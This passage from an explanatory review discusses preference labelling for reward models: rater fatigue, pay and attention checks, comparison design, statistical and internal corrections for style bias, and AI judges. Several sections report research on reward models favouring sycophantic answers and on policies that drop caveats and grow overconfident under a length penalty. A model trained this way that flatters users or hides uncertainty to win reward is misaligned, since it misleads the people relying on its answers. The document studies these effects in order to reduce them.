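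People who switch applications often may be less attentive in general. Comparing each person's days with one application to their days with several would remove lasting differences between people, but a bad day could still cause both errors and switching. Applications also select their test questions differently, so a worker who tries several may face a different mix of questions. Thomas and colleagues do not claim that switching causes the errors.

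Switching between applications could still do some harm, because workers need time to learn each new set of instructions. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to one application or several, with equal hours and the same test questions. Until someone runs that experiment, the Bing result is a stronger argument against making raters learn many jobs in one day than against varying the prompts within one job.

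The kind of variety also matters. Alternating preference tasks with labelling harmful content would break the monotony, but it could cause the carry-over of strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe.

### Hourly pay and piece rates

Paying raters per label can reward them for putting in less effort. Suppose a rater earns 50 cents per label and spends three minutes on each, which comes to $10 an hour. If the rater stops checking facts and spends two minutes instead, pay rises to $15 an hour. Hourly pay removes that reward. It also makes breaks easier to take, since a rater on piece rates would lose a sixth of their earnings by taking an unpaid ten-minute break every hour.

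Raters paid by the hour still have some reason to save effort, because checking is tiring. The Bing raters were paid hourly, and their judgments still drifted during a session. Thomas and colleagues did not compare the two forms of pay, so the argument for hourly pay in preference labelling is based on incentives rather than a measured improvement in labels.

Quality thresholds are a common way to limit careless work under either system. On Microsoft's platform, the people who set a task can require a minimum level of agreement with known answers, with other workers, or both. Workers who fall short may lose access temporarily or permanently. Thomas and colleagues warn that experts may set the threshold too high because they underestimate how confusing a task is for a beginner, and they suggest offering training instead.

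Some experimental evidence suggests that thresholds work by selecting people rather than by making them more careful. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, a stricter threshold changed who kept working but hardly changed average accuracy. In preference labelling, a threshold based on agreement with other workers may also exclude raters who still check the content, because they will disagree with the others if most have come to rely on style.

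### Paying for effort that nobody can see

An employer who wants to pay for careful judgments first has to measure care. Liu and colleagues address this with their model of raters who sometimes flip a coin. The employer can check a rater's labels against an expert's, or show the rater some pairs twice and see whether the choices match. In either case, the chance that a label passes the check is

pass rate = (1 + c × share of pairs judged attentively) / 2

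where c measures how informative the check is. A rater who always flips coins passes half the time. For expert checks, c is low when the responses are close, because two attentive people will often disagree. If the rater and the expert would each choose response A 70% of the time, c is only 0.16. For repeated pairs, c depends on how consistently an attentive rater makes the same choice.

The calculation below uses the formula to compare a fully attentive rater with one who is attentive on 80% of pairs. The last column gives the number of checks needed to tell them apart, using the same 5% and 80% standards as the earlier sample-size calculations.

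| Type of check | Fully attentive rater passes | 80% attentive rater passes | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, where both would choose A 70% of the time | 58% | 56% | About 7,500 |
| Expert, where both would choose A 90% of the time | 82% | 76% | About 330 |
| Repeated pair, where attentive raters repeat 95% of choices | 95% | 86% | About 90 |
| Repeated pair, where attentive raters repeat 68% of choices | 68% | 64% | About 1,400 |

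Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about experts through different reasoning. On three of four preference data sets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checks per rater. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the employer might as well hire the experts to do the labelling. The researchers therefore favour repeated pairs, assuming that attentive raters rarely change their minds, which may be too optimistic. The last row uses the 68% found in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

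The model includes two ways of turning the results into pay. A bonus contract adds a fixed sum if the rater passes enough checks. In the model, this motivates raters mainly when they are near the threshold, because someone safely above it gains almost nothing by trying harder. A linear contract raises pay steadily with the share of checks passed, so extra care always raises expected pay.

Both contracts leave the employer worse off than if effort were visible, but the loss shrinks faster under the linear contract as the number of checks, n, grows. The loss is roughly proportional to 1/n for linear contracts and 1/√(n log n) for bonuses. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut it to a quarter of its size under a linear contract, but only to about 44% under a bonus. Liu and colleagues derived these results mathematically and did not test them by paying real raters.

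The model also assumes that a rater's attention stays constant through the day and that inattentive raters choose at random. This leaves out the problem that matters most for style, which is that inattentive raters may follow a simple rule instead. A rater who always picked the longer response would give the same answer whenever a pair with different lengths was repeated, and would look more careful than one who reconsidered close calls each time. Paying for consistency could therefore encourage raters to use style as a shortcut.

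A safer test would use pairs in which the worse answer looks better, such as a well-formatted response with a factual error and a plain, correct one. A rater who relied on style would fail it. But if raters learned to recognize these pairs, they might start to distrust good formatting everywhere, which would bias the data against well-formatted answers.

### Assigning work by mood and fatigue

A system could send each item to whoever is in the best condition to judge it, instead of giving everyone the same schedule. Mortágua (2025) simulated such a system in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra. In active learning, a model selects the examples it would learn most from, and people label them. The system ranked the available annotators by past accuracy, current mood and recent workload.

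The simulation had three groups of 30 annotators and five data sets, including handwritten digits and wine quality. An annotator became tired after 50 labels within two consecutive periods of the day, and more tired with every 20 labels after that. Each increase in tiredness lowered accuracy by an assumed 2% in one version and 4% in the other. Each point of mood on a ten-point scale changed accuracy by an assumed 6%.

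The system produced 37% more correct labels than choosing annotators by past accuracy alone when the simulation applied a 2% penalty for each step of fatigue, and 42% more when the penalty was 4%. Models trained on those labels were only 2.5% and 3.7% more accurate. An improvement was almost certain, because the system used the same information about mood and fatigue that the simulation used to generate errors.

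The gain is probably this large because the comparison is weak. A system that assigns work only by past accuracy may keep choosing the same few people. If one person received all 408 labels in two periods, their fatigue would rise by 18 steps and they would lose 36% or 72% of their accuracy. Sharing the work equally among 30 people would give each about 14 labels in the same time, far below the number at which simulated fatigue begins. Simple rotation would therefore prevent fatigue in this simulation without monitoring, though it would give up the benefit of choosing the most skilled annotators.

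With real people, the system would need a continuous measure of how they feel. Mortágua suggests self-reports or physical measurements, such as pupil size and heart-rate variability, and the physical measurements may be more precise. Raters who lose work whenever they report being tired have a reason to hide it. Sensors would give employers sensitive information about raters' health, which makes them far more intrusive than counting labels and hours.

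Preference labelling adds another difficulty, because there is often no correct answer to show which raters are in the best condition. If the system sent most pairs to cheerful raters, the labels might be more consistent, but they would still depend on the raters' state, since they would reflect what cheerful people prefer.

### A plan for one day of labelling

This plan is for a rater who takes two to three minutes to compare each pair of responses. The rater works from 9:00 to 11:00, 11:30 to 1:30 and 2:00 to 4:00. Each session has two 55-minute blocks with a ten-minute break between them. The rater judges at most 20 pairs per block, or 120 a day, which leaves an average of two and three-quarter minutes per pair.

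In the table, "tested" means an experiment in some setting has found an effect on the quality of judgments. "Inferred" means related findings support the idea, and "untested" means the idea rests on advice, custom or theory.

| Element | What it is meant to reduce | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Three two-hour sessions | Fatigue | Tested, with exam scorers |
| Half-hour gaps between sessions | Fatigue | Untested at this length |
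| Ten-minute break without reading | Fatigue and boredom | Inferred; diversions made some crowdworkers stay longer but did not measurably improve accuracy |
| Limit of 20 pairs per block | Fatigue and hurry | Untested |
| Two or three pairs per prompt, then a new topic | Mental effort and boredom | Inferred from sentence editing, search labelling and surveys |
| One set of instructions all day | The effort of switching jobs | Inferred, weakly, from the Bing records |
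| Five practice pairs each morning, left out of the data | Shortcuts in the first few choices | Inferred from surveys and search labelling |
| Hourly pay that includes breaks | Hurry | Inferred from incentives |
| Extra pay that rises steadily with accuracy on pairs where the worse answer looks better | Choosing by style without checking content | Untested |
| Freedom to stop early without losing that day's pay | Labels given while exhausted | Untested |

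The plan's breaks add 27% to the cost of each label. At $20 an hour for all seven hours, each pair costs $1.17. A rater who worked straight through at the same pace would judge about 153 pairs, at 92 cents each. Spending the extra money on more labels instead would reduce random error, but not a bias that tired raters share.

To test whether the extra cost is justified, a developer could randomly assign raters to this schedule or to one without breaks, with the same hourly pay and the same 120 pairs. Keeping the number of pairs equal avoids the problem in the micro-break studies, where the groups did different amounts of work. The comparison should use the last pairs of the day, when any benefit of rest ought to be largest, and measure how much weight raters give to style as well as how accurate they are.

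## Comparison design and statistical correction

A good schedule may keep raters fresher, but it can't guarantee unbiased labels. Developers can also arrange comparisons so that a rater's state has less influence on the result, or estimate the bias afterwards and subtract it. Comparison design is safer where it works, because every statistical correction requires someone to decide how much of raters' liking for a style is bias.

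### Order, timing and position

Suppose raters choose a formatted response over an equally good plain one 55% of the time when fresh and 65% when tired. A developer compares two new models, which both use headings, with an older model that doesn't. All three are equally good. If raters judge one new model in the morning and the other late in the afternoon, the first scores 55% and the second 65%. If the software mixes all the pairs at random across both sessions, both score about 60%. The comparison between the new models is then fair, but both still score about five points higher against the older model than they would with fresh raters.

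Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing the rating work for all compared systems at the same time. They also suggest having raters judge some documents in more than one batch, which would show whether standards had changed between batches.

A preference for one side of the screen is easier to cancel. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained crowdworkers the same page of search results on a white background and on a neon green one that made the text hard to read. The crowdworkers preferred the green page 32% of the time when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. In a second test, experienced raters gave more than 50,000 judgments on about 5,000 pairs, and being on the left raised a page's share by about 2%. De Langis and colleagues found no preference for either position among crowdworkers who compared model responses.

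Showing each page equally often on both sides cancels the position effect and puts the green page at 26.5%, but it doesn't remove the noise from random choices. If nobody really liked the green page, 53% of the crowdworkers must have chosen at random to produce that figure. Balancing also doesn't remove style bias, because a response keeps its headings whichever side it appears on.

### Repeated and matched pairs

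Developers can show a rater the same pair twice with the sides swapped. A rater who picks the same response both times is probably reacting to the text, but one who picks the same side may be reacting to position. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how alike models' responses are, used such repeats after a long delay. Every second rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. That standard would be loose for preference labels, where one point can separate a slight preference from a tie.

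The same study included pairs of identical responses. In preference labelling, such pairs could reveal a rater who favours one side, because the two responses differ only in position.

Repeated items also show how much raters' judgments change over time. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of search labelling in which raters sometimes saw a near-identical copy of a document they had already judged. The raters gave the copy a different label 15% to 24% of the time, and in some collections this became more likely as more time passed.

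Repeated comparisons can't expose a rater who always picks the longer response. Matched pairs keep this shortcut from affecting the labels because both responses have the same length. Pairs can also be matched on headings or bold text so that neither response gains an advantage from them.

Pairs matched on length contain no information about how long an answer should be, so a policy trained only on them might keep the starting model's habits. A mixture of matched and unmatched pairs is more useful, because pairs that match on a feature help to measure content quality and pairs that differ on it show how strongly raters favour it.

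### Ties and clearer questions

When two responses are equally good, raters who are forced to choose may decide by style. Suppose a fifth of pairs are equal in content and raters pick the formatted response in 65% of them. If raters favour neither style in the other pairs, formatted responses win 53% of all comparisons instead of 50%. A "no preference" option could remove most of that difference.

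Ties are more common between closely matched models, where style is most likely to decide the choice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that 11.4% of votes were ties in the median pair of models on LMArena, and 21.1% among closely matched models. The differences between models looked larger when ties were discarded than when each tie counted as half a vote for each model.

A reward model can also learn from ties. In simulations for *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), a model that allowed for ties estimated the true differences in reward more accurately than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and its advantage grew as ties became more frequent. The simulations assigned tied pairs a random winner, but real raters who have to choose may favour the better-looking response, so forced choices could do more harm in practice.

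Projects differ in whether they let raters call a tie. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) could mark both responses as invalid but couldn't call them equally good, while raters for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer "about the same".

Raters may call ties to avoid work. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual raters called between 0% and 25.7% of pairs ties, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. A tie called to avoid work still does less harm than a guess based on headings, unless raters use ties mainly for pairs that require careful reading. Those pairs would then drop out of the data, leaving the easy choices based on style.

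The wording of the question also matters. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Repeating items doesn't reveal this problem, because each rater can apply their own meaning consistently.

A concrete rubric could ask which response contains fewer factual errors, then which is easier to use. Raters would find it harder to skip the content, though one judgment may still influence the other, as it did among Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. None of these studies tested whether a rubric helps tired raters in particular.

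### Why agreement filters can keep a bias

Many projects keep only pairs on which several raters agree. This removes random errors, but it can strengthen an error that raters share. In an invented example, three raters independently judge a pair in which one response is accurate and the other is better formatted. The developer keeps the pair only if all three agree.

| | Fresh raters | Tired raters |
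|---|---|---|
| Chance that one rater picks the accurate response | 60% | 25% |
| Chance that all three agree | 28% | 44% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts for the accurate response | 77% | 4% |

The filter keeps more of the pairs from tired raters than of those from fresh raters, and it makes the tired raters' bias look like near-certainty. Attention checks don't prevent this if tired raters still read enough to pass them.

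Raters may also agree more about style than content. In the study of similarity between models' responses, the correlation between raters' judgments was 0.69 for form and 0.45 for meaning. If preference raters behave similarly, filtering for agreement will tend to select pairs where raters choose based on form.

*JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels produced by people and AI together, assumes that judges may agree because the label is right or because they share a bias. It estimates the probability of each explanation and updates the estimates as new judgments arrive. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a filter for panels of AI judges that gives less weight to judges whose errors tend to coincide. Nine judges with independent errors give a pair a score of 3, the square root of nine, and correlated errors lower the score. To measure the correlation, a developer needs some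 pairs with trustworthy answers, which agreement alone can't provide.

### Subtracting the effect of style

A developer who already has biased labels or a biased reward model can try to remove the effect of style from the scores. The simplest correction is

corrected score = original score − (estimated style weight × amount of style)

Suppose a reward model gives a 300-word response a score of 2.0 and a 150-word response a score of 1.7. The developer estimates that each 100 words adds 0.3 to the score. Subtracting this effect leaves the longer response with 1.1 and the shorter one with 1.25, so the shorter one now scores higher.

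But longer answers may score higher partly because they contain more useful information. If that accounts for half of the estimated effect, the developer should subtract only 0.15 per 100 words. A then scores about 1.55 and B about 1.48, so A still wins. The developer can't determine which correction is right from a regression of scores on length.

Thomas and colleagues suggest adjusting for differences between raters. A rater's harshness cancels out in side-by-side choices, so the useful adjustment there is for how strongly each rater favours a style. Another option is to filter or weight raters by consistency, though Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this would produce a better reward model.

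### A correction for rater bias, step by step

Ferrara and colleagues built a correction for rater bias into DPO. The developer first names a feature that software can detect. For length, a response counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Each rater then gets a bias, the log-odds that the feature adds to a response's appeal.

DPO gives every response an implied score, equal to β times the log of how much more probable the response has become since training began. Let u be the winner's implied score minus the loser's. The corrected method estimates the probability of a label as

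1 / (1 + e^−(u + b))

Here b is the rater's bias if only the winner has the feature, the negative of that bias if only the loser has it, and zero if both responses or neither has it. Training fits the policy and the biases together. Setting every bias to zero gives ordinary DPO.

Each label moves the policy in proportion to one minus this probability, so a label that the bias already explains has less effect. Suppose raters favour long responses by 0.8 units and so pick them 69% of the time when quality is equal. At the start of training, when u is zero, long responses win 69% of the time with a weight of 0.31, and short ones win 31% of the time with a weight of 0.69, so their effects cancel. In ordinary DPO, both kinds of win would have a weight of 0.5 at that point, and the policy would learn to write longer responses.

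The labels can't separate a shared bias from real quality, so Ferrara and colleagues start the bias terms at zero and the policy at the original model. In their experiments, the bias terms then absorbed most of the shared preference, and the policy stayed closer to its original behavior. A developer can instead choose a target, such as using a feature in half of all responses, but both approaches involve deciding how the model should write.

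In the experiment with planted name biases, the method removed 81% to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO caused. The table covers a second experiment, which used 30,847 judgments from MultiPref to compare the method with two earlier length corrections, R-DPO and SamPO. The gap measures how much better a policy predicts raters' choices when the responses differ in length than when they don't. A positive gap means the policy still favours longer responses, and a negative gap means it now favours shorter ones.

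| Method | Average tokens, 0.5-billion-parameter model | Gap | Average tokens, 8-billion-parameter model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| Ferrara and colleagues' method | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |

Their method removed about half of the added length. R-DPO removed more but overshot, so the policy came to prefer shorter responses on pairs where length differed. The reward model used to measure quality scored longer responses higher, so it is harder to tell whether the responses also became better.

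Developers can apply this correction without knowing who made each label. Estimating one bias for all raters produced nearly the same policy as estimating a separate bias for each. Individual estimates can identify unusual raters, but Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating these estimates as personal data.

Statistical correction could be extended to target fatigue. Developers can use labels to estimate how raters differ if they have judged some of the same pairs, but not to estimate the bias that all raters share. A developer could therefore treat each person's early and late labels as if they came from two raters, estimate how much the person's liking for a style changed, and subtract only that change. This would preserve the preferences raters have when they are fresh.

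Nobody appears to have tried this. A single bias term also can't represent a rater who stops checking facts, so the model would need a content weight that changes during the session, as in the audit regression described earlier.

### Editing the reward model

Developers can also correct a finished reward model without new labels. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to a bias. For length, they took correct answers to maths problems and made wordier versions of them. If h is the reward model's internal representation of an answer, subtracting the average h for concise answers from the average for wordy ones gives a direction, p, which they scale to length 1. They then remove that direction from every new answer:

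corrected h = h − α × (amount of h in direction p) × p

With α = 1, the answer's whole component in that direction disappears.

In a test of five reward models, one older model favoured wordy answers, but several newer ones penalized wordiness so heavily that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one. Applying a standard length penalty to those newer models would worsen this bias against wordy answers.

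In tests that selected the best of many responses, removing the length direction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04 on general prompts. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% on maths problems, while average accuracy on a broad benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method did not work for sycophancy. The five reward models preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise get right. Removing a direction for agreement either also reduced agreement with users who were right or had other drawbacks.

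*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares three corrections. The first subtracts a fixed penalty per character. The second estimates how reward varies with length and removes that effect. The third, the paper's own method, finds internal units that track features such as length and bold text and holds them at typical values. The table gives one reward model's accuracy on a benchmark that varies style.

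| Correction | When the better response has more style | When the better response is plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated length effect removed | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Internal units fixed | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Removing the estimated length effect left overall accuracy unchanged but moved the errors from plain responses to stylish ones. Fixing the internal units did not shift errors in this way, but it also did not help in the cases where this reward model misjudged responses because of their style.

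BIASREDUCER, by Liu and colleagues, adjusts for several features at once and chooses which to correct on each new data set. Across five reward models, it raised accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points on the LMArena votes that went against style, but this test favours any correction of this kind. More usefully, policies trained with one edited reward model were less wordy and less sycophantic, and an AI judge rated their overall quality as comparable.

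### What a length correction can take away

Some people do want longer or more structured answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, reports that human raters' preference for length varies by language. The preference was strongest in Hindi, where raters chose the longer response 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. A single correction for all languages could remove a real preference in one language while leaving a bias in another.

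Shinoda and colleagues showed the trade-off in a trained policy. They used a reward model to label responses, then trained a Llama model on the labels. Adding a length penalty to the reward model cut the policy's average response from 2,193 to 1,571 characters or tokens (the unit isn't stated). The policy's win rate against a reference model fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. Whether the penalty helped depends on how much users share the judge's preference for longer responses.

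### When removing one bias strengthens another

A correction can also shift training pressure from one feature to another, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. In their experiment with a small Llama model, they also tried subtracting a penalty for each token, and they ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
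| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the correction had worked. Without the penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence both stayed at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

The model probably drops expressions of doubt because they take up space. At the strongest setting, a 20-token caveat lowers the reward by 1.6 points, which is a large incentive to drop it when β is 0.02. Reward models often favour confident answers too, so nothing in the reward offsets this penalty. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall in accuracy came from overconfidence and how much from other effects of writing less.

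Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift between length and formatting. At its published strength, R-DPO cut a small model's answers to an average of 138 tokens, but the share containing formatting rose to 70%, from 62% under ordinary DPO.

Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and prompt, they found that responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty might therefore favour agreement, although sycophancy did not clearly change in the training experiment.

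Tests on a fixed set of responses can't reliably detect substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four cases that have identical test results but different starting models. After training, one correction succeeds, another succeeds with a side effect, a third strengthens another bias, and a fourth removes too much.

They also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select responses or train a policy briefly, with at least two different starting models. Developers should then check correctness and measure changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

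### AI judges as a substitute for raters

Language models can also replace human raters. They don't get tired or bored, and they can be very consistent. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeated measurements from political science, a model made the same choice in 98.6% of 493 identical comparisons. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so 68% of the time, though their task was different and their repeat choices came three days apart. But swapping the order of the options changed nearly 9% of the model's choices.

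Consistency also doesn't make a judgment right. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) makes this point about its own results, in which a model's assessments of research papers were more repeatable than people's.

*PRIMEAPE* tested AI judges for position and length biases. On average, they favoured the first response for every criterion and in every language. Most also preferred longer responses more often than people did, by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, though two small models preferred them slightly less often. When people called a tie and a judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. Several of these judges are older models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

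Developers can cancel a judge's position bias by showing each pair in both orders, but that may not make its verdicts more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that pick a score from a list. Some favoured the first score and others the last. Varying the order removed this bias but detectably improved agreement with people in only 8 of 12 tests, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias.

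AI judges may favor familiar text, as human raters do. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that they score predictable text higher than people do, and tests whether training after the initial text-prediction stage makes this worse. The study followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

Training made the stories more predictable. The average surprise per token fell by 7% to 9% in one family and by about 24% in the other. But when the trained judges were asked which story was better, none had an estimated preference for the more predictable one that grew by even 1 percentage point. The data are compatible with growth of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

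One family of judges already leaned slightly towards predictable stories before this training, so the result doesn't show that the judges were free of familiarity bias. The paired stories also came from different stages of training, which makes a taste for predictability hard to separate from a taste for later models' writing. The researchers tried to create pairs that differed only in predictability, but too many of the less predictable stories no longer made sense.

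The judges' other tendencies changed more. When asked which story was more creative, trained judges in both families favoured longer stories more strongly than untrained judges did, and display order affected the final versions more. One judge chose a scrambled copy over the original story 87% of the time when asked which was more creative, but passed the same test when asked which was better. Developers should therefore test a question's wording on an AI judge before relying on the answers.

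*AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can replace human raters, acknowledges that a model that repeats people's errors will agree with them. If the human labels come from tired raters, the AI judge that agrees with them most may be the one that reproduces their shortcuts.

An AI judge might be more useful as a fixed reference. A developer could have the same version of a model judge every pair that people judge, with the two responses shown in both orders. If the pairs appear in random order and human raters increasingly choose formatted responses that the model rejects as a session goes on, the change must come from the people. The model's bias would matter less for this purpose because it stays the same.
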